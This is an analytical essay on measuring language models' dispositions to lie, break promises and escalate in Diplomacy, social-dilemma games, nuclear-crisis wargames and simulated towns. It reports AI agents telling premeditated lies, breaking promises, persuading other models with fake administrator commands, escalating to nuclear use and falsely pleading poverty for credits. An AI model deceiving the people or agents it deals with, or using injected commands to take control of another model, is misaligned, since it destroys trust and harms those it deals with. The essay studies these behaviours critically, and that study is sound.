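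Comparing two agents' profiles takes even more games, because the results of both agents in both seats add noise. Suppose we want to know whether o3's lead over Kimi-K2 changes when they play Austria instead of France. If scores vary as much as in the existing benchmark, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change requires about 75 games for each model as each country, or 300 in total. o3 cost $12.50 per game in 2025, so its 150 games would cost about $1,900 at that price.

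Simpler games make large samples more practical. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues analysed Werewolf results that average more than 3,000 games per model as the Seer, enough to measure a win rate in that role to within one percentage point. An experimenter who can run only 21 games of Diplomacy should still play three as each country. The results for each country will be too noisy to interpret, but the average will cover the whole map, and other researchers can combine the games with their own.

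## When does a record of lying or aggression show a disposition?

An agent's position affects how it behaves as well as how often it wins. A Diplomacy player with five neighbours has to make more deals than one in a corner, and will probably break more of them. We therefore have to allow for an agent's position before concluding from its broken deals that it is treacherous, just as we do when judging its skill.

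Public accounts of language models playing Diplomacy tend not to separate a model's effect from that of the country it played. In its article on the 2025 games, Every described o3 as scheming and manipulative, and wrote that Anthropic's Claude models would "often stubbornly opt for peace over victory". The public part of the article doesn't define a lie or a betrayal, or explain how Every assigned countries to models, so a model may have seemed peaceful because its country faced little conflict. If a chart of later games showed Claude models lying and betraying most often, the models might have changed, but so might the countries they played, how long they survived or what counted as a lie.

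The article opens with a threat from DeepSeek's R1: "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Every took this as a sign that the model had chosen aggression unprompted. But Russia and Turkey both border the Black Sea and often fight over it, so anyone playing either country is likely to threaten a fleet there eventually. To learn whether R1 is unusually aggressive, we would need to know what other models wrote in the same position.

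In a launch post for the games, Every said it wanted to see whether an AI "was able to lie and betray". One convincing lie is enough to show that a model is able to lie. To find out whether it tends to lie, we also need to know how often it was honest when it could have lied.

### Lies, broken promises and betrayals

A promise about a future move is a lie if the agent already intends to do something else. An agent can also break a promise because it changed its mind or made a mistake. A betrayal is a broken promise that harms someone who relied on it. Game records show which promises an agent broke, but not what it intended when it made them.

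The private plans that agents wrote in *When Agents Lie* give some evidence of intention. The study counts a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent's plan already named a different action and the agent carried out that plan. In groups of five copies of GPT-5.2, more than 96% of broken announcements were premeditated in the Diner's Dilemma, but only 4.5% were in a game where everyone loses unless somebody volunteers to give up some of their payoff. The plans are also text that the model generates, so they may not reflect what determined the action.

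Breaking an announcement does not always hurt anyone, so two models with similar rates of broken announcements can behave differently. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish at the others' expense. Copies of GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of their announcements and all ended up ordering the expensive dish, for a payoff of 2 each. Copies of Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4%, but they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, for a payoff of nearly 3 each.

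In Diplomacy, a broken promise can also be a sign of incompetence. In their benchmark, Duffy and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o pick out France's promises and another check them against France's next orders. If France failed to act, that counted as a broken promise. A model that promised support and then wrote an invalid order would therefore look treacherous. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders.

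The four models in this analysis broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another country's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. However, honest players who made mistakes with their orders would produce much the same pattern, because a support order has to match an ally's move exactly, while a player can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing.

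The judging adds further uncertainty. When the researchers ran GPT-4o at three settings of randomness on 50 messages, the verdicts agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By these figures, chance alone would have produced 68% agreement, so the judges' agreement was halfway between chance and perfect. The judges were also copies of one model, so they could share the same mistakes.

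### Why counts mislead

In Every's games, each model could send up to five messages before each set of orders. With two sets of moves a year, a country eliminated at the end of 1905 could have sent at most 50 messages, and one that survived to the end of 1920 could have sent 200. If both sent the maximum and lied in the same share of their messages, the survivor would have told about four times as many lies. A player reduced to a single unit also has few ways to betray anyone, whatever its character.

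*Deception Scales*, a web page about language models playing the four-player bargaining game So Long Sucker, shows how much a comparison can depend on what we count. It lists 237 "gaslighting phrases" for Gemini and 12 for Kimi, but 41 "private contradictions" for Gemini and 38 for Kimi. It doesn't give the number of messages or turns for either count. Gemini may have had more turns in which to deceive, because the last survivor wins, and Gemini won 90% of the longest games with talking while Kimi won none. According to *SLS-Bench v1*, from the same project, the models also faced different opponents. The project plans to fix this by testing every model in one seat against the same three opponents.

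An *opportunity-adjusted rate* is the number of times an agent did something divided by the number of times it had the chance. In an invented example, agent A plays Germany, which has five neighbours, and agent B plays Turkey, which has two.

| | A as Germany | B as Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Turns played | 20 | 10 |
| Promises made | 80 | 20 |
| Promises broken | 12 | 5 |
| Share of promises broken | 15% | 25% |

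A broke more than twice as many promises as B, but it also made four times as many, so B broke a larger share of its promises.

### Which chances should count?

Dividing by the number of promises treats every promise as an equal opportunity to cheat, but many are easy to keep because breaking them would gain nothing. Suppose A could have profited from breaking only 20 of its promises and B only 10, and all the promises they broke were among these. A then broke 12 of 20 (60%) and B broke 5 of 10 (50%). Changing only the denominator has made A look more treacherous than B.

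The right denominator therefore depends on what we want to know. A neighbour deciding whether to believe a promise needs the share of all promises that the agent breaks. To measure whether the agent resists temptation, we need the share it breaks of the promises that were tempting to break, and we have to decide which ones those were. A promise may be worth breaking only to a player who sees a clever attack, so a weak player can look honest because it didn't see the attack.

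Agents also create some of their own opportunities, so adjusting for opportunities, which removes the advantage or disadvantage of the seat, can also remove part of the agent's character. An agent that offers peace to every neighbour so that they leave their borders unguarded gives itself many chances to betray them. If it attacks only one neighbour in ten, its rate of betrayal per promise will be low, even though insincere promises were part of its strategy. Another agent might refuse to make any promise it could be tempted to break. Its rate would be based on a few easy promises and would not reflect its care in choosing them.

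The promises in the Diplomacy benchmark show both effects. Kimi-K2 mostly promised to join attacks, which all four models often failed to do, while Qwen3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly promised neutrality. We can adjust for this difference by applying each model's rate of breaking each type of promise to the same mix of promises, here the average of the four models' mixes.

| | broken, own mix of promises | broken, same mix for all |
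|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 51.2% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-Small | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 | 44.2% | 46.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 34.2% | 35.6% |

(Gemini's 34.2% pools all its promises, and so differs slightly from the 35.2% average over games given earlier.)

Kimi-K2's lead over Mistral-Small shrinks from 5 points to less than 1. Gemini-2.5-Flash stays far below the others because it broke the smallest share of every type of promise. This is better evidence that it was more reliable, at least as France. But each model played only eight games, and some of the rates depend on few promises. For instance, only 5.4% of Mistral-Small's promises were to join attacks.

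The breakdown also shows that Kimi-K2 broke 49% of its defensive promises, such as pacts not to attack, while the other three models broke between 19% and 34%. If this difference, which the overall rate hides, holds up in more games, it is a better reason to distrust Kimi-K2 than that rate is. However, using the common mix removes the effect of Kimi-K2's many offers of joint attacks, and a model that keeps making offers it won't honour is also unreliable.

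Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, avoided this problem by assigning each model's promises. They told each of nine models what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. They did this for every possible set of announcements in six one-round games, so all the models had the same opportunities to break a promise.

In one of the games, three people fish in a lake, and each can catch up to five fish. If the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose you announce a catch of two and the others each announce three. If they keep their word, you can take three without harming anyone. If you had also announced three, the total would already be nine, and taking more would leave you with nothing.

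On average, the models broke a promise in 73% of the cases where they could gain by it without making the group worse off, but in only 38% of the cases where they would gain at the group's expense. How the cases are divided depends on how the researchers measured the group's welfare. In the fishing example, catching your third fish does no harm if welfare means the total catch, but it does if the fish left in the lake also count.

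Assigning promises makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the choice of what to promise. A model may also treat an announcement it never made as less binding, and the instructions told it to maximise its own outcome. Shi and colleagues found that when most models broke promises, they usually didn't acknowledge it in their reasoning. They concluded that the models were pursuing payoffs without reflection more than deliberately deceiving. That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. The agents in *When Agents Lie* chose their own announcements, and they had planned most of their broken promises in advance.

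### Putting different agents in the same position

Experimenters can remove much of the difference in agents' opportunities to lie or attack by putting every agent in the same position. In a *matched-state replay*, they save a game at a chosen moment and have each agent play on from there many times in the same seat. Every agent starts with the same units, neighbours and history, so a difference in conduct that persists across the replays comes from the agents.

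Duffy and colleagues call their version Critical State Analysis. They replay a single turn between 20 and 120 times, which takes about an eightieth of the computation of the same number of full games. One experiment is set in the spring of 1920, when every other country regards Turkey as an enemy. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro each played Turkey, with Mistral-Small in the other six seats. Turkey had to improve its relations using a prescribed method, such as reason, a sincere apology or lying, and the researchers ran 20 replays for each method. An attempt succeeded if another country stopped calling Turkey an enemy.

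Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and fake administrator commands, inserted into messages to make the recipient obey, succeeded 31% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved little without the fake command. These results measure how well the models can deceive Mistral-Small, but not which model is most inclined to lie, because every model was instructed to lie. To study that inclination, the researchers could have let Turkey choose its own method and counted how often each model chose to lie.

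Comparing several agents also helps to identify aggression that comes from the rules. Fifteen models played *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game in which rushing for nuclear weapons was the dominant strategy. The study attributes this largely to a rule that made launches secret and simultaneous. If nearly every agent attacks in a given position, an attack there is weak evidence about any one agent's disposition.

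More replays of one position make the estimate of an agent's behavior more precise for that position only. Suppose an agent betrays its allies half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between positions. After 120 replays of one randomly chosen position, the estimate of its overall rate still has a standard error of about 20 points. Splitting the 120 replays evenly among 12 randomly chosen positions would reduce the error to about 7 points.

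Replays also can't show how often an agent would have reached a position by itself. Suppose two agents both betray an ally in 20% of calm positions and 60% of desperate ones, but one is reckless and spends half its turns in desperate positions, while the other is careful and spends only a tenth there. Replaying the same positions with each agent would show no difference between them, even though in full games the reckless agent betrays allies on 40% of its turns and the careful one on 24%.

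An agent's conduct in a position it would never have reached itself can also be misleading. A model that normally keeps its alliances may behave strangely when it takes over a country that all six others hate, with a history of hostile messages that another model wrote in its name. One remedy is to take saved positions from every agent's own full games, have all the agents play all of them, and report how often each agent reached each kind of position in its own games.

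### Was Mistral-Small ever passive?

Duffy and colleagues also used replays to develop the aggressive instructions described earlier. They did this in three steps, and Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell with each one.

| Instructions | Hold orders |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
| Support your own attacks first, then your allies' moves | 45.8% |
| Take risks, because even failed moves force enemies to defend | 40.8% |
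| Attack, with targets for captures and more examples of support | 24.1% |

Mistral-Small may have held in the first version because it didn't know what else to do, though someone who had watched only that version would probably have called it timid. Duffy and colleagues suspect that the models had seen little Diplomacy strategy in training. The software also substituted a hold when a model repeatedly failed to give a valid order, so some of the holds may have been failed attempts to move.

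A related test with Devstral-Small supports this explanation. In an early version of their paper, Duffy and colleagues report that more of its orders succeeded when the prompt repeated the legal moves in a short list, or explained support with 12 examples. Removing the record of past orders also helped, because models tended to be influenced by what they had ordered before. A model that copies its own earlier holds can therefore keep holding for many turns after a single cautious one.

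The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that Mistral-Small was passive by disposition, but it doesn't show that the model was disposed to aggression either. The last set of instructions practically ordered it to attack and gave it more information about how to do so. To separate the effect of the urging from that of the information, an experimenter could explain that holding captures no territory, without urging the model to attack. If its use of holds fell almost as much as it did under the last instructions, ignorance would be the better explanation for its earlier passivity.

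Models also differ in how much they respond to such instructions. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025) reports that aggressive instructions turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender", while Claude Sonnet 4 was already strong without them. GPT-5's passivity disappeared with a new prompt, but its responsiveness to instructions may be a more lasting trait. GPT-5 will still play passively with a basic prompt, so a description of its character has to include the instructions it was given.

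### Experts who did not know the players

Experienced players can notice things that statistics don't measure, such as whether someone makes a good ally. But they may see brilliance or menace in ordinary moves if they know a famous program made them. After the Diplodocus tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore asked three expert Diplomacy players to judge the bots from games with anonymous labels. The experts saw one game per country from each bot, so their judgment of a bot's character didn't depend on whether they had watched it defend Austria or expand as France.

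All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest bot, though they disagreed about which version. Each also named a version of Diplodocus as the bot they would most like to cooperate with. The second judgement is closer to a judgement of character, and it suggests that a bot can win often without seeming unpleasant to play next to.

Three opinions are a small sample. Two of the tournament's four bots were versions of Diplodocus, so if the three experts had picked at random, they would all have picked a version of it one time in eight. They may also have preferred Diplodocus as a partner because its play was familiar. Its training kept it close to human play, while DORA learned through self-play and had habits that people might find hard to read.

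Anonymous labels don't hide the course of the game either. A reviewer who sees a bot win may interpret its earlier moves more generously, much as observers of the quiz experiment credited the questioner with greater knowledge. Experimenters could reduce this effect by stopping each game before the result is clear. Because nobody could send messages in these games, we can't learn from the review whether any of the bots would lie.

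### Mischel and his critics

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people have dispositions that show up across situations. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Children who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely to cheat in another. Walter Mischel drew on this and many other studies in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) to argue that measures of a trait rarely correlate above about 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation.

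A correlation of 0.3 is weak. If honesty in two situations has this correlation and follows a bell curve in each, someone who is more honest than average in one has about a 60% chance of being more honest than average in the other, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. Many readers concluded that character was mostly an illusion and that situations determined behaviour.

Mischel's critics had two good replies. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that a single action is a poor measure of a trait, just as a single question is a poor measure of knowledge, and that averages over many occasions are much more stable. If behaviour in any two situations has a correlation of *r*, the averages over two separate sets of *n* situations have a correlation of

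*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If single observations correlate with each other at *r* = 0.3, the average of *n* = 10 observations has a reliability of 0.81. We may be unable to predict whether someone will lie tomorrow but still predict fairly well how often they will lie over a year.

David Funder and Daniel Ozer added in 1983 that situations are not especially powerful by the same measure. They converted the results of several famous experiments on the influence of situations into correlations and got values of around 0.4. A weak correlation for a trait therefore doesn't mean that the situation explains everything else.

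Mischel accepted that people differ in lasting ways, but he thought that averaging discarded some of the most interesting differences. He later studied these differences with Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright at a summer camp for children. They recorded how each child reacted to particular events, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, even though one lashed out mainly at other children and the other mainly at adults. These patterns tended to recur over the summer. Mischel and Shoda called them "if … then" profiles because they describe what a child tends to do if a particular event happens.

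Epstein's averages and Mischel's profiles are compatible and together give a usable standard. A disposition is a stable pattern of responses across situations, even if the response differs from one situation to the next. The pattern has to recur in new cases, because a profile with a separate entry for every situation can describe any past record perfectly, including one produced by chance.

By this standard, the large variation in *When Agents Lie* doesn't rule out dispositions. The table shows the games in which groups of copies broke the smallest and largest shares of their announcements.

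| | smallest share | largest share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

Each of these models might have a stable profile, but no single rate of honesty describes any of them. Part of the profile is how the model reacts to experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90% in every round. A one-round test would have found hardly any difference between them.

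Each of these results comes from 20 separate runs, which is a good start. But all the runs of a game used the same rules, and the paper acknowledges that some of the patterns may depend on the wording of the prompt. A stronger test would keep the payoffs the same, change the story, and check whether the model that lied to fellow diners also lies to business partners.

Other researchers have measured such profiles directly in repeated games where two players each choose whether to cooperate. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes the resulting "strategic fingerprints", which show how likely each model was to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Anthropic's model was the most forgiving after a betrayal, followed by OpenAI's. These fingerprints are more useful than an overall cooperation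 rate, because a model that is rarely betrayed has few chances to show how forgiving it is.

In Diplomacy, how often an agent breaks its promises might depend on whether it is stronger than the player it made them to. Suppose agent A breaks 50% of its promises when it is stronger and 10% when it is weaker, and agent B does the reverse. If each is stronger half the time, both break 30%. In a seat where they are stronger 80% of the time, A breaks 42% and B 18%. In a seat where they are weaker 80% of the time, the figures swap. The agents' dispositions are the same in both seats, but we would draw opposite conclusions from their records about which is more honest.

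Duffy and colleagues found that most models classed more of the other countries as enemies as they gained supply centres. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, and according to Every it softened its view of other countries as it grew stronger. Strength is partly confounded with time, because countries are usually large only late in the game, when relations have become more extreme anyway. Comparing large and small countries in the same game year would help separate the two.

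R1 could have a stable disposition even if, as Every remarked, its personality changed with the country it played. For example, R1 might become hostile whenever it is strong, and some countries become strong more often than others. An experimenter could test this by having R1 replay strong and weak positions as each of the seven countries. If its hostility followed its strength whichever country it played, the apparent changes in personality would come from one consistent disposition.

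## Do simulated wars and societies reveal what models are like?

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries at war and placed them in imaginary towns. These simulations look more like the situations people worry about than Diplomacy does, but they are harder to interpret because the experimenter often assigns each agent's goals as well as its starting position. If an experimenter warns a model that defeat will mean prison or death for its country's leaders, and the model then launches missiles, the warning is part of the reason. An assigned goal is therefore part of the agent's environment, like its army or its borders.

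### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in longer crises between two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

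One player led State Alpha, which had more nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which had a larger army. Alpha was always the aggressor, and each model played both sides. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Seven scenarios set the stakes, such as the loyalty of allies or the survival of the government.

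Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21. The exception must be the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went further in 40 turns than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. A King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the figure to threats instead. The two are easy to confuse because both sides also made nuclear signals in 95% of games.

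The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for them, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation.

The game's rules are another possible explanation. The player who chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a wider gap between the two players' actions meant a larger gain. A lead of five points won the game. A player who made a concession while the other attacked would therefore lose territory faster than one who only held back. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities gained less territory if no one had yet used a nuclear weapon. The models could not see the numbers behind the menu of actions, but they could see the territory change after each turn.

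Random events could also only escalate the conflict. Between 5% and 15% of nuclear-level actions set off an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more aggressive. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. Payne counts these two cases in the totals for nuclear war, so some of the tactical nuclear use may also have been accidental.

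The length of the menu and of the games matters even more for the 95% figure. Four of the 30 actions involve firing nuclear weapons. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If they had picked at random, the probability that neither ever fired a nuclear weapon would be

(26/30)³¹ ≈ 1%

Random players would therefore have used nuclear weapons in about 99% of games of this length. The observed rate of 95% is slightly lower, so it does not show that the models were unusually willing to use them. The lack of concessions is more informative, because random players would have made one on 27% of their choices, but a sensible player who noticed how territory changed hands might also have avoided concessions.

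### The same model with and without a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline, only a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table shows the models' average action on Payne's hidden scale, where all-out conventional war is 100 and a limited nuclear strike is 450. The wins exclude games between copies of the same model.

| | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Won, no deadline | Won, deadline |
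|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was much more restrained than the other models in open-ended games but about as aggressive in games with deadlines, so the effects of model and situation interacted. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all its games with deadlines.

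The deadline may not be the whole cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win an entire mining concession. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories. The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from the first-strike scenario, where Payne reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds, before the deadline was enforceable.

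The uneven spread of scenarios also affects the ranking. GPT-5.2 won 50% of its games against other models and Gemini won 33%, but two-thirds of these games had deadlines, which suited GPT-5.2. If games with and without deadlines counted equally, GPT-5.2 would have won 37.5% and Gemini 31%, so most of the gap would disappear.

Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it was erratic and often described unpredictability as a strategy. Some of this came from the script, which described Beta's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated when it explained its style. But the script can't explain all of it, because all three models played Beta, yet Gemini appealed to unpredictability on 29% of its turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 on none. Payne also found that each model's style persisted on both sides. These differences are better evidence about the models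 than the 95% figure, which pools all three.

### Objectives or training data?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame that at first produced much less escalation. Their AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border, setting their own agendas and describing their moves in their own words. The players avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In a third test, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

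They suggest that escalation in wargames is "a function of game objectives, not model disposition", but acknowledge that they ran each test only a few times, which cannot settle the matter. They also don't know which difference between their game and Payne's mattered. There were at least two, since Payne's players had assigned goals and chose from a menu.

It is unclear from their summary whether Red kept its extra weapons in the third test. If it did, the third test differed from the second only in Red's objective; otherwise, it differed from the first only in that respect. Either way, one comparison isolates the effect of the objective, but we can't tell whether that effect would have been the same with and without the extra weapons.

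The small number of runs is a bigger problem. Suppose each test was run three times, and nuclear war broke out in all three runs where Red had the objective and in none of the three where it didn't. If the objective made no difference, chance would put all three wars in the runs with the objective one time in 20. That result would be fairly good evidence that the objective mattered in this game, but it wouldn't show whether another model would have reacted the same way.

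Even if objectives affect how models play, dispositions may too. If told to "settle the dispute on your terms", one model might launch a nuclear strike, while another might impose a blockade or offer to buy the land. Both would have followed the instruction, but they would differ in an "if … then" disposition. Payne's games provide a hint of this. In the scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed far below nuclear use for 40 turns. However, each pairing played that scenario only once.

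According to League and Dawson, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) instead attributes language models' escalation to training text that is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and contains relatively little reasoning about how to calm a crisis. This explanation could account for why models from three companies all used nuclear weapons readily, since their training text probably overlaps a great deal. The explanation fits less well with League and Dawson's first two tests, in which the players found peaceful solutions by themselves.

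The two explanations are compatible, because an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on coercive parts of its training text that it wouldn't otherwise use. Changing a game's objectives can't test the role of the training text, but researchers could test it by training copies of a small model on different amounts of strategic writing, or by having people play the same game with the same instructions. If people launched nuclear weapons about as often as the models did, there would be little need to attribute the launches to the training text.

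### An experiment that could separate them

A *factorial* experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could show how much the model, the objective, the menu and the side each contribute. A tested model would play against the same opponent in every game, and the opponent would always set its own agenda. The experimenter would vary four things:

- the model (three of them)
- its objective (its own agenda, or an order to settle the dispute on its terms)
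- its moves (free text, or a menu of 30 actions)
- its side (Red or Blue)

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The explanations predict different results.

| Main cause of escalation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Objective | every model uses nuclear weapons more often under orders to win |
| Menu | every model uses them more often when it sees them on a list |
| Side | nuclear use depends on which country the model leads |
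| Disposition | the models differ even with the same objective, menu and side |
| Disposition that depends on the objective | the order to win changes some models much more than others |

With 20 games per combination, the experiment would need 480 games, about 23 times as many as Payne's. Half would include the order to win. If nuclear use is near 50%, the estimated effect of the order would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, precise enough to detect any effect worth worrying about. Comparing two models' responses to the order, as in the last row of the table, would take more data. The difference between them would have a standard error of about 11 points, so only a large difference would be detectable.

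Free-text moves also need a judge to decide what counts as nuclear use or a concession. The judge should not know which model wrote the move or what that model's objective was. The experimenter should keep the deadline the same in all 480 games or add it as a fifth factor, which would double the number of combinations.

### Five towns on one map

Simulated towns give agents more freedom than wargames do. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns, each with ten agents, that the AI agent company Emergence AI ran for 15 days each. The towns had the same map of more than 40 places, the same ten roles, the same laws and the same starting resources. The agents could talk, write, vote on new laws, steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. A different model controlled all ten agents in each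 of four towns, and the fifth town had a mixture of the four models.

The figures below come from the company's own report, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within 7 days) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all died in about 4 days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

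The reported crime counts are inconsistent. Fortune (2026) gives 183 crimes for the Grok town in its article but 180 in its headline. The discrepancy for the mixed town is harder to explain, because a table of crimes by agent in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237 instead of 352.

Keeping the map and the roles the same was a good design choice. It rules out the possibility that the Gemini town had 683 more crimes than the Claude town because its agents lived closer together or had more to steal at the start. The cause must be the models, chance, or the way small early differences grew.

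The Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but it also lasted much longer. Violations made up a similar share of the agents' actions in both towns, at 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but this is poor evidence of a peaceful disposition, since its agents failed to keep themselves alive.

The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed cases of agents begging for credits by falsely claiming to have none. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected lies against the record of each agent's credits and confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. Some of these cases were the same lie told to several neighbours, and the Claude agents had more time to lie than the Grok agents did.

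The instructions also encouraged some of the violence. Each agent had a need for influence, and its instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, while warning that violence was a crime. The "conflict mediator" was told to create conflict, including through "physical confrontations", and the "intel specialist" was told to take what it could. In the Grok town, the first recorded fight was between these two. The Claude agents had the same instructions and never punched anyone, so the instructions did not make fighting inevitable. The towns therefore show how the models respond to instructions that reward violence but also call it a crime. The models might rank differently in a town that did not reward intimidation.

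Each agent's instructions also named the model that powered it. An agent told it is Grok may behave as it thinks Grok would, based on what people have written about Grok. An experimenter could test this by removing the name or giving some agents the wrong one.

### Fifty agents, five observations

The five towns had 50 agents, but these are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because the agents in a town react to one another. On the first day in the Grok town, the intel specialist, Blackbox, punched the conflict mediator, Anchor, who punched back at once. About an hour later, another agent, Flora, threatened and robbed Anchor, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. By the end of the day, five agents had broken the law. If Blackbox had not punched Anchor, some of these crimes might not have happened.

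Statisticians measure how alike the members of a group are by the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if agents in the same town are no more alike than agents in different towns, and 1 if they all behave identically. With *m* agents in each town and *n* agents in total, the amount of independent information is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 50 agents in towns of ten, the effective sample size is 50 if ρ, the correlation between agents in the same town, is 0. It is about nine if ρ is 0.5, and five if ρ is 1. We can't work out ρ from these towns because each model had only one town to itself. Agents in the Gemini town may resemble one another because they run on Gemini or because the same feuds affected them all. The safest approach is to treat each town as one observation.

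Retaliation can also turn a small difference between models into a large difference between towns. Suppose each crime provokes *r* further crimes on average. One unprovoked crime then leads to a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

If each crime provokes an average of *r* more in retaliation, one unprovoked crime leads to an average total of five crimes when *r* is 0.8 and ten when *r* is 0.9. Two models could be equally likely to start a fight and almost equally likely to hit back, yet one model's town would have twice as many crimes as the other's. The number of crimes therefore doesn't directly measure the strength of a disposition.

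Emergence AI ran each kind of town several times. It says the numbers varied but the overall pattern was the same, which makes it less likely that the contrast between the Claude and Gemini towns was a fluke. But it published only one "representative" run of each, so we can't tell how much the numbers varied. The company sensibly says it is not making causal claims about the models.

Publishing a crime total for every run would help more than running the towns for longer. By the same arithmetic as for the wargames, if the model made no difference, three Claude towns would all have fewer crimes than three Gemini towns only one time in 20. With four towns each, it would be one time in 70. Akkil and colleagues found that the towns had already diverged within the first week. The five 15-day towns took 75 days of simulation, enough for ten one-week towns, two of each kind.

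More runs on the same map would still not show how the results depend on the map. In the apple commons, a few walls changed how unequal a group of identical learners became. With cheaper energy, the GPT-5-mini agents might have lived long enough to show how they treat one another. If everyone had to pass through one square to earn credits, even the Claude agents might have had something to fight over. To find out, an experimenter would have to run every model several times on each of several maps. Four models, three maps and three runs of each combination would make 36 towns.

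### The Claude agent that turned to theft

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents "remained peaceful in isolation" but took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours.

Akkil and colleagues report that the mixed town had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. Of the 8,168 actions they took together, three broke the law, all by Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had been burning down buildings for days. After Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

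It is hard to tell from this whether Claude was more likely to commit crimes in the mixed town. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town. If the other nine agents there were about as active, all ten took roughly 18,000 actions without a violation. If Claude agents were equally likely to break the law in either town, three unrelated violations would all fall in the mixed town about 3% of the time. But the three violations were part of one quarrel, and a single quarrel would fall in the mixed town 31% of the time.

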